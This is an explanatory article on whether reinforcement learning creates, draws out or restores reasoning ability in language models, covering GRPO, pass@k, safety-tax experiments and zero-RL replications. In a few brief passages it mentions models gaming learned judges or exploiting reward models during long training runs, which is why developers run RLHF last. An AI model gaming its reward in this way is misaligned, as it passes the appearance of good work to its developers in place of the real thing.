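# Does reinforcement learning give reasoning models new abilities, or restore abilities lost in alignment training?

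## Three explanations for the gains from reinforcement learning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out working in ordinary text, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Developers produce such models largely with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model generates answers, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and an update to the model's parameters makes similar answers more probable. The gains can be very large. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported a training run that raised a model's average score from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students.

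Researchers disagree about what explains a rise like that. The training may have added an ability that no earlier version of the model had. It may have made the model reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Or it may have restored an ability that the model had after its first training on text and partly lost when its developers trained it to be a polite assistant. The answer matters for deciding where to spend computing power. If RL only restores lost abilities, gentler assistant training would get the same result with less computing power. If RL only makes occasional successes regular, its gains should level off once there are no occasional successes left to work with.

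### The training of a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Base models are sometimes trained on more than raw text. After pretraining, the Olmo team trained its models on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, deliberately including instruction data and samples of step-by-step thinking. Some of what RL later brings out in such a model is therefore something its developers had already trained into it.

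The next stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. It can teach much more than format. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, fine-tuned a base model on about nine million examples, many containing reasoning written by other developers' models. After SFT alone, the model scored 90.8% on the 2025 AIME. The RL stage for reasoning that followed lowered this score to 88.0% but raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 68.2% to 73.5%. Someone who saw only the finished model might credit RL with mathematical ability that came from SFT.

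Preference training then teaches the model to give answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and RL trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Safety fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse or otherwise handle harmful requests. Instruction tuning, preference training and safety fine-tuning together make up alignment training. If alignment training lowers the model's performance, researchers call the loss an alignment tax, or a safety tax when safety fine-tuning is the cause.

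Reasoning models get their name from their training with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses a program to check answers and rewards the correct ones. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares these rewards with those used in RLHF. An explanation of opportunity cost has no single right wording, so RLHF needs a trained model to score its clarity and accuracy. If the task is to sum the primes below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final number from the answer and compare it with 77. For a programming task, the checker runs the model's code on test cases.

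Laboratories order and mix these stages differently, and the order determines what RL could repair. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model behind the AIME figures above, applied RLVR directly to a base model without any fine-tuning first, a procedure researchers call zero-RL. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes the longer process used for DeepSeek-R1. The developers fine-tuned the base model on worked reasoning, ran RLVR, and used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples. They then went back to the original base model and fine-tuned it on 800,000 examples that included these. A last round of RL combined further reasoning training with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

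Other recipes also leave behaviour until late. Chang and colleagues run RLHF as the last of eight stages because a model can game a judge more easily than a checker, and they want to limit how long it has to do so. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) likewise defers chat, style and instruction following to the final RL stage. The Olmo 3 reasoning models instead went through SFT, then preference tuning, then RLVR. The Olmo team also made several zero-RL versions from the same base model, which let *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compare 13 Olmo checkpoints that share a base model but differ in their later training.

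Safety fine-tuning often follows reasoning training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step pipeline in this order, modeled on DeepSeek-R1. *ThinkSafe* (2026) gives one reason for the order, which is that reasoning training can weaken the guardrails from earlier safety training, and developers then have to rebuild them. When safety fine-tuning comes last, RLVR has already ended and cannot undo any safety tax, so the tax stays in the finished model.

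So for each experiment, it helps to know exactly which model the RL run started from. Papers can make this unclear by using the term "base model" loosely. Strictly, a base model has had no alignment training, but the "base model" in Huang and colleagues' results is an instruction-tuned version of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and so had already been through alignment training.

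### One GRPO update on one problem

RLVR needs a rule for updating the model based on rewards. A common choice is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares several answers to the same question.

Take the question "What is 17 × 24?", whose answer is 408. The model samples eight answers, each with its own chain of thought. Two arrive at 408 and receive a reward of 1. Six go wrong, perhaps by dropping a carry, and receive 0. The mean reward of the group is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. GRPO then gives every answer an advantage:

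advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

The update pushes up the probability of both correct answers, token by token, and pushes down the probability of all six wrong ones. The push on each correct answer is three times as strong as the push on each wrong one. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so if a correct answer contains a muddled step that didn't affect the result, the update reinforces that step too. To keep the change small, clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one update, and a penalty term grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

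One such step has little effect, so developers repeat it many times. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run used 16 answers per question and 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps. If, after some training, three of the eight answers to the multiplication are right, the advantage of each falls to +1.29. A single right answer among the eight would get +2.65. The advantage keeps falling as right answers become more common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. GRPO is therefore well suited to making rare successes more common.

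If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update except through the penalty term. The same happens when all eight succeed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a model that was learning to issue search queries. All its attempts failed the format check in the same way, so the reward stayed flat. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and RL could begin. Chang and colleagues drop questions that their model already solves and, in most stages, questions that it never solves.

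A model that seems never to solve a problem may solve it occasionally if given more attempts. If it succeeds with probability 1 in 1,000, about one in 125 groups of eight attempts will contain a success, and training will strongly reinforce that success. If the probability is exactly zero, there will be no success to reinforce, however long training runs.

RL could in principle create a new ability, even though it reinforces only text that the model itself has produced. The model changes with each update, and after thousands of updates it may produce text that the starting model would practically never have written. Lambert also notes that improvement on the training questions carries over to questions the model has not seen, so practice on easier problems could raise a near-zero success rate on a harder one. How far this happens in practice is an empirical question.

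### Measuring ability with pass@k

A score based on one attempt per problem cannot separate an ability that is absent from one that is rare. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

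If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 72% in 128 attempts and 92% in 256.

In practice nobody knows p. The obvious remedy is to measure the success rate over some number of attempts and put it into the formula, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives answers that are too low on average. The curve flattens as p grows, so an overestimate of p adds less than an equal underestimate takes away. Their alternative is to generate n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

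pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain only failures. For the multiplication above, n is 8 and c is 2. With k = 4 there are 70 possible selections, of which 15 contain only failures, and the estimate is 79%. Putting the measured rate of 25% into the first formula would have given 68%. The estimator assumes that the answers are independent draws from the model and, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, it needs n to be reasonably large relative to k before it settles down.

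A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and it can distinguish two models that score the same on one attempt. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 50% for every k. A model that solves each problem half the time also scores 50% on one attempt, but over 99% on eight. The second model can solve more problems, but is less reliable on those it can solve. Training that made the second model more like the first would reduce the number of problems it can solve without changing its single-attempt score.

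The measure has weaknesses at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 64% of the problems given 1,024 attempts at each. Guessing is much less likely to produce code that passes a set of tests. The measure can also miss problems that a model is able to solve. If a model solves a problem three times in a thousand attempts on average, about one in twenty runs of 1,024 attempts will contain no success. And because a language model gives every possible text some probability, it could produce any correct answer given enough attempts. A usable definition of a new ability therefore has to refer to a realistic number of attempts.

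### What each explanation predicts

A new ability is one that neither the base model nor the starting model shows under any reasonable prompting and sampling. A latent ability is one that the base model has but uses rarely or unreliably. A restored ability is one that the base model showed, later training weakened, and RL brought back.

Suppose a laboratory tests a model on 100 ledger problems. Each lists twenty deposits and withdrawals in three currencies and asks for the final balance to the penny, so a guess would almost never be right. The starting model gets 2% right on the first attempt, and after RLVR it gets 70%. At least three explanations could account for this gain.

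In the first case, the base model and the starting model both solve the same two easy problems every time, and neither solves any of the other 98 in hundreds of attempts, whatever the prompt, so RL produced a new ability. In the second case, both models solve each of the 100 problems about once in fifty attempts, when they happen to use a careful line-by-line layout, and RL made the model use that layout regularly. In the third case, the base model reached 70% when given a few worked examples in the prompt. Its developers then fine-tuned it on short customer-service replies, which led it to answer without showing any working, and RL restored the working.

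| Explanation | Base model: pass@1, pass@256 | Starting model: pass@1, pass@256 | Trained model: pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ability | 2%, 2% | 2%, 2% | 70% |
| Latent ability | 2%, 99% | 2%, 99% | 70% |
| Restored ability | 70%, about 100% | 2%, 99% | 70% |

The rows for latent and restored ability differ only in the base model's column. This is because GRPO can restore a weakened ability only if the starting model still succeeds occasionally, and testing that model alone can't show whether the ability was weakened or always weak. To detect restoration, an experimenter also has to test the base model, and a fair test needs prompts suited to a model that was never trained to follow instructions.

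Many experiments therefore address only one half of the dispute. Shao and colleagues found that their RL raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers but did not change pass@k, which counts against new ability. But they compared the trained model with an instruction-tuned starting model, so their experiment doesn't show whether the ability had been stronger before instruction tuning. Showing that a base model can solve a problem in 256 attempts doesn't separate latent from restored ability either, because we would expect that result in both cases. Testing for restoration requires comparing how often the base model and the starting model succeed in their first few attempts.

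Zero-RL applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without alignment training first, so any gain must come from latent or new ability. Restoring lost abilities could still contribute to the gains when RL starts from an aligned model.

A single gain can also have more than one explanation. If the base model had solved 30% of the ledger problems on the first attempt, the starting model 2% and the trained model 70%, the gain from 2% to 30% would be restoration, and the gain from 30% to 70% would need another explanation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that short RL runs mainly draw out latent ability and that sustained runs can add a modest amount of real reasoning.

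In support of restoration, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* that RL mostly recovers general competence that heavy SFT has compromised. An overlapping team develops this argument further in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025). In support of latent ability, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reasoning of current RLVR models stays within what their base models can already produce. In support of new ability, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced ProRL, a prolonged form of RL training. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they hold that long enough training lets a model solve some problems that the base model missed under extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that they found this on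 tasks where the base model did poorly to begin with.

"Restoration" in this literature usually has a narrower meaning than a reader interested in alignment might expect. The damage in Jin and colleagues' experiments came from SFT on particular tasks, mainly an arithmetic card game, which taught the models nothing about refusing harmful requests. Evidence that RL repairs damage from too much card-game training is weak evidence that it repairs damage from preference training or safety fine-tuning. RL could repair such damage only where those stages come before it and remove some reasoning ability.

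## How much reasoning ability alignment training removes

Restoring lost reasoning ability can explain a later gain from reinforcement learning only up to the amount that alignment training removed. Published estimates of this loss range from none to two-thirds of a model's benchmark score. Much of the variation comes from how developers do the alignment training and which model researchers use for comparison.

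The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, defines the alignment tax broadly as the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one, in developer time, computing power or performance. RL can restore only the lost performance, and researchers measure that from different starting points. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) starts from the pretrained model:

alignment tax = score of pretrained model − score of safety-aligned model

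*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a finished reasoning model's score drops after safety training, counting any rise as a drop of zero. The reasoning training came before this drop, so it could only have restored ability lost earlier, which would show as a drop from the pretrained model's score.

### Early measurements

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with SFT and RLHF to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. In 2022 it reported that RLHF had lowered the model's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and called this loss an alignment tax. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RLHF stage made most of the losses much smaller. The tests required little extended reasoning, so the results are weak evidence of how alignment training affects mathematical ability.

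The GPT-4 technical report (2023) compared the base model with the model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, so RLHF did not lower the average score. The base model was well calibrated, meaning its confidence in an answer closely matched how often that answer was right, but the RLHF model was much less so. Multiple-choice questions are a weak test of long reasoning, though, and OpenAI noted that free-response questions would not allow a fair comparison, because the sampling method favoured a model that follows instructions.

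Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* that RLHF caused forgetting. Of the remedies they tried, averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise between alignment and retained skills. But when Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) averaged pairs of more recent models in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, they found no reliable benefit. In one case the averaged model repeated words and phrases and usually failed to reach an answer.

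### The safety tax on a reasoning model

The best-known evidence of a large loss comes from Huang and colleagues, who coined the term "safety tax" for reasoning models. They started with s1.1-32B, an instruction-tuned Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on a small set of worked reasoning examples. They then fine-tuned all of its parameters for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses.

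Huang and colleagues tried two datasets for alignment training. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every example has the same chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, which another group built, the model reasons at length about the request before it responds. To measure safety, Huang and colleagues gave each model 1,000 unseen harmful requests and had a moderation model judge the answers.

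| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen instruct model | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals lowered the model's score by about 31 points, more than the 23 points it had gained from its reasoning training. It ended up worse at mathematics than the instruct model it came from. The refusal training took ten minutes on eight GPUs. Training on SafeChain lowered the score by about 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. The AIME drop after SafeChain was three problems out of 30, which could be chance, but the model also answered 14 fewer of the 198 GPQA questions and 21 fewer of the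 500 MATH500 problems correctly. SafeChain's developers had reported that their data improved reasoning on some tests, which these results contradict.

The loss of reasoning ability varied between models. Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two more reasoning models of the same size. After SafeChain training, LIMO-32B lost 8 points, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, lost just 1 point, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. After DirectRefusal training, both models lost about 15 points.

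One plausible cause of the DirectRefusal loss is that repeated examples of one-sentence thinking taught the models to think too briefly about mathematics as well. Huang and colleagues didn't report the length of the models' chains of thought on the reasoning tests, which would help to check this. If brevity is the cause, the models may still have much of the ability they seem to have lost.

The experiment has two limits as evidence about RL. The reasoning model's makers trained it with SFT on reasoning examples and no RL, and the safety training came last. The study therefore shows that safety fine-tuning can severely damage reasoning, but it doesn't show that RL repairs the damage. Testing that would require running RLVR on the damaged model. Huang and colleagues also caution that their findings might not carry over to safety training that itself uses RL.

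### How the loss depends on the training method

Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little because SafeChain's reasoning came from a DeepSeek model and so resembled what the model would have written itself. Xie, Huang and colleagues tested this idea on the smaller s1.1-7B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning on DirectRefusal cut the model's average accuracy on four reasoning and knowledge tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. They then asked s1.1-7B to restate the reasoning and the refusals in its own words, and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the result. That copy's accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and 96.3% of its responses were safe, compared with 99.5% after training on the original data.

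Restating a fixed one-sentence thought probably made it longer and more varied as well as more familiar, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of style. Restating helped much less with STAR-1, a safety dataset that already contains careful reasoning. Accuracy was 40.7% after training on the original dataset and 44.1% after training on the restated one.

Some of the measured loss probably comes from unusable answers rather than lost ability. After fine-tuning on a third dataset, R1-ACT, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Random guessing would score around 10%, since most questions have ten options. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer within its 5,000-token limit.

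De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, controlled the content more closely. To teach a small Qwen model a trait, such as concern for animal welfare, they had GPT-4.1 write a set of responses, then had either GPT-4.1 or the small model rewrite them to make the reasons more explicit. Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites left the small model with a lower GPQA score than training on its own rewrites. Rewrites by Sonnet 5, a more capable model, also lowered the score, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved it about as well as the small model's own. The effect on the score seems to have depended on how close the text was to the small model's usual output, not on how capable the writer was. However, the small model's own rewrites taught the trait less strongly.

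A larger experiment in the same paper bears more directly on restoration. It started with an existing alignment method that fine-tunes Qwen3-32B on reasoning and responses written by Claude Opus, so that the model answers in line with a written philosophy. This training lowered the GPQA score. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed in generic instructions with Qwen3-32B's own answers, the model recovered most of the loss and kept the intended behaviour. Sonnet's answers to the same instructions did not help. When they added Qwen's answers only after the alignment training, the GPQA score still recovered, but the model partly lost the intended behaviour.

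Generic instructions are unlikely to teach a model graduate-level science, so the recovery suggests that the model still had the ability but had become worse at using it. RL might produce a similar recovery because it also trains a model on text that the model writes itself, but these experiments used only SFT.

Developers can also reduce the tax by limiting how much the parameters change. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

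W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B is a tall matrix with r columns, A is a wide one with r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. A small r restricts the correction to a few directions, and with r = 1 it is a single column multiplied by a single row. Full fine-tuning has no such restriction. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the changes it made to a 14-billion-parameter model and found that the effective number of directions was between about 40 and 100 in most layers.

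They trained on DirectRefusal, the dataset behind Huang and colleagues' largest losses. Full fine-tuning again made the models safe and less accurate. With LoRA at r = 1, the best versions of the 7-billion-parameter model were more accurate than the original on every mathematics, science and coding test, and scored only about 0.03 lower on safety than with full fine-tuning. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a little accuracy. Picking the best version after seeing the test results makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Even so, training on the same refusals reduced accuracy much more with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, so most of the accuracy loss in the original experiment was not necessary for learning to refuse.

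Safety training can also use RL instead of SFT. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on STAR-1 with each method. SFT made the model safer and left its AIME scores largely intact, but noticeably lowered its GPQA score. RL also made it safer and slightly raised its score on the 2024 AIME. That exam has only 30 problems, so the slight rise is stronger evidence that RL avoided a large loss than that it produced a gain.

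Sun and colleagues also use RL, and they change the update rule to protect reasoning. At each step they compute one update direction that improves safety, s, and another that improves reasoning, g. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product s·g is negative, they replace s with

s − (s·g / |g|²) g

The method removes the part of the safety update s that points against g, the direction that improves reasoning. What remains is at right angles to g, so a small step along it should leave reasoning performance roughly unchanged. Suppose s = (1, −1) and g = (0, 1). Their inner product is −1, so s points partly against g, and removing that part leaves (1, 0). Sun and colleagues report that the method makes models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters safer without reducing their general reasoning. However, they train on mathematics and code at the same time, so gains in those subjects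 could be hiding some damage.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. The experiments above support that advice. A safety tax reported in one study reflects the model, dataset and training method used, and a different dataset or method could give a very different figure.

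### Safety lost during reasoning training

Reasoning training can make models less safe. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, it more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. Jia and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with an ordinary instruct model of the same size. On prompts that invite deception, the reasoning model scored 0.35 out of 1 for safety and the instruct model scored 0.91. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared instruct models with matched reasoning models made by SFT, by RL or by imitating a stronger model. The reasoning models were more accurate but did worse on at least one measure of trustworthiness, and SFT preserved the original behaviour least.

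A model may behave differently after alignment training without having lost any ability. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 16.4% to 18.9% in the 4-billion one, although each model's parameters stayed the same. A drop in reasoning scores after alignment training may likewise come partly from a change in how the model responds.

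Latif and colleagues also tracked safety through the training stages of Olmo 3, whose 7-billion-parameter base model has an assistant branch and a reasoning branch. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. SFT reduced this to 3.0% in the assistant branch and 8.9% in the reasoning branch. Preference training then made both branches less safe, and RL made them safer again, with final rates of 3.9% and 7.6%. The branches used different data, so the gap between them can't be attributed to reasoning training alone. But in both branches a later stage partly undid the effect of an earlier one, so this can happen within a normal training pipeline.

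### Forgetting across standard training pipelines

Researchers designed most of the safety-tax experiments to show or fix a loss of reasoning ability. To find out what happens in ordinary practice, Harmon and colleagues tested nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after a stage of training, on about 100 sets of questions. They separately counted the questions that a model got right before the stage but wrong after it, and those that it got wrong before but right after. An average score can hide both changes, because a model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others keeps the same average.

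Guessing can look like forgetting on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses on every four-option question will be right the first time and wrong the second on 19% of them (0.25 × 0.75). Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the losses that guessing would produce:

expected losses from guessing = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

where k is the number of options. They also gave the base models worked examples in the prompt to show the expected answer format. Without such examples, some base models specialised for code seemed to have forgotten far more, often because they buried their answers in program code.

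The results for mathematics problems without multiple-choice options show what instruction tuning did to five general-purpose models. All figures are percentages of the problems.

| Model | Base model solved | Lost | Gained | Instruct model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.4 | 2.5 | 14.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 2.6 | 18.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.5 | 2.8 | 21.6 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.7 | 3.9 | 18.6 | 33.4 |
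| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 14.0 |

Every model gained far more than it lost, but Qwen2.5-32B still lost about a fifth of the problems it had solved before training, and Llama lost more than two-fifths. Some of these losses are probably noise, because the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model solves a problem half the time both before and after training, and is tested once at each stage, the problem has a one-in-four chance of being counted as lost.

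Harmon and colleagues think the gains largely reflect easier access to what the base models already knew, since instruct models respond well to plain questions while base models often need carefully written prompts. On that view, alignment training itself brings out latent ability and gives RL a better starting point.

Losses were larger in other subjects. Llama lost 25.3 points and gained 3.9 in the Culture category, which consists of just two tasks, on sports and film recommendations. Qwen2.5-14B lost 23.4 points and gained 5.1 in general knowledge. Logic scores mostly improved in the larger models, but instruction tuning cut the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised for programming, from 41.2% to 25.3%. The 32-billion-parameter coder model improved on the same questions. Later training may therefore have more reasoning ability to restore in small, specialised models than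 in large, general ones.

These comparisons run from the base model to the finished assistant, so gains at one stage could hide losses at another. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, a family of open models trained with SFT, then preference training, then RLVR, and it published the intermediate models too. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.2% after SFT, 84.3% after preference training and 87.6% after RLVR. On the harder MATH test it scored 31.5%, 42.0% and 43.7%. Preference training raised both scores, so it left no overall loss in mathematics for RLVR to repair, and it raised them by more than RLVR did.

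Ettinger and colleagues found that the mathematics reward rose steadily and the code reward fluctuated moderately during the RL stage of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A rising reward is consistent with all three explanations, so these curves can't show whether the model was recovering lost abilities.

### How much is left to restore

Harmon and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much restoration could contribute to a large gain in reasoning. They tested Qwen2.5-32B as a base model and as an instruct model, along with s1.1-32B, the reasoning model made from that instruct model. The three scored 18.7%, 33.4% and 64.3% on the open-ended mathematics problems. Instruction tuning raised the score overall but lost 3.9 points' worth of problems that the base model had solved. The reasoning training then gained 32.2 points' worth. Even if those included every lost problem,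 restoration would account for only 12% of the gain. The reasoning training was SFT, but an RL run starting from the same instruct model would have had the same 3.9 points to recover.

The estimate depends on how well the test brought out the base model's ability. The base model might have scored higher with better prompts, which would mean that instruction tuning removed more ability. But the base model would have to score about 49%, more than two and a half times its measured score, for its lead over the instruct model to equal half of the later improvement.

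Benchmark scores also can't rule out that alignment training damages a model's underlying reasoning in ways that appear only on harder problems or in later training. Some researchers think instead that alignment training changes refusals and style more readily than knowledge and reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* finds evidence compatible with this view in selected models, but not enough to conclude that alignment training generally leaves core reasoning unchanged.

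Typical alignment training seems to leave RL a few percentage points of mathematical ability to restore in large general-purpose models, and it usually raises their overall mathematics scores. The losses of 30 points or more come from fine-tuning every parameter on short or unfamiliar safety data, which in these experiments was done after the reasoning training. Restoration could explain a large share of RL's gains if developers ran RL after such fine-tuning, as in the experiments on repair after SFT. It would not explain large mathematics gains well in models like Tülu 3, whose scores were already rising before RLVR began.

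## Reinforcement learning on models with no alignment training

Zero-RL starts from a base model, which has lost no abilities to alignment training. If RL worked mainly by restoring such losses, zero-RL would produce small gains. Its gains are large, although much of the published improvement comes from poor measurement of the base model.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known zero-RL run started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers put each question in a fixed template that introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant. The template asked for reasoning inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags, and neither depended on how the model reasoned. The developers avoided learned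 reward models for reasoning because a model can exploit them during a long run.

The model's average AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the final score to 86.7%. The model learned easy problems first. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, accuracy on levels 1 to 3 soon reached 90–95% and stayed there. Accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

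The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Part of this growth came after step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both the average length and the score jumped. A chain of thought that hits the limit before reaching an answer earns no accuracy reward, so a higher limit can raise the score even if the reasoning is no better. The change may also explain why sources report different final scores. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives 71.0%, the figure in the first version of the DeepSeek report, from January 2025. The 77.9% figure comes from the revised version, which covers training after step 8,200.

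Nature published the revised version in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, peer reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to say more about the model's training data. DeepSeek says that it pretrained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But the pages included a lot of mathematics and code, and some contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concludes that the base model had seen many examples of worked reasoning and could already produce plausible solutions, which RL could then identify and strengthen. DeepSeek therefore favours something close to the latent-ability explanation.

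The revised version also addresses contamination, which occurs when test questions or their solutions appear in the training data. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a ten-token sequence with a test question or reference solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. A paraphrased question could still get through, and the pretraining data ran to July 2024, several months after the AIME 2024. The 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad is a better check because it took place after that date, so memorised solutions to its problems can't explain the results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant made from the same base model, scored 43.2%.

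### Open replications

Other groups soon got gains from zero-RL on much smaller models. Open-Reasoner-Zero, released in February 2025, was the first such run with public data and code, according to Lambert's *Lecture 5*. Its developers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO that usually trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. They used simple rules to reward answers and did not penalise the model for drifting from its starting point.

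*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, the model scored 82.4% on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and 47.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, at 64.6% and 30.1%. The two papers used different settings, so the 18-point gain on each benchmark is approximate.

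Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest replication, applying GRPO to ten base models from several families. Each run used about 8,000 problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format. All ten models' average scores across six mathematics tests rose, by between 9 and 22 points. The table shows the scores of seven of these models before and after RL.

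| Base model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 5.3 → 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 | 10.6 → 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 28.4 → 78.5 | 19.4 → 39.6 | 11.3 → 29.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 78.6 → 92.0 | 43.6 → 70.6 | 27.6 → 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 | 40.3 → 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.5 → 90.2 | 63.6 → 80.2 | 37.2 → 59.5 |
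| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.9 → 95.9 | 68.6 → 82.4 | 45.9 → 61.9 |

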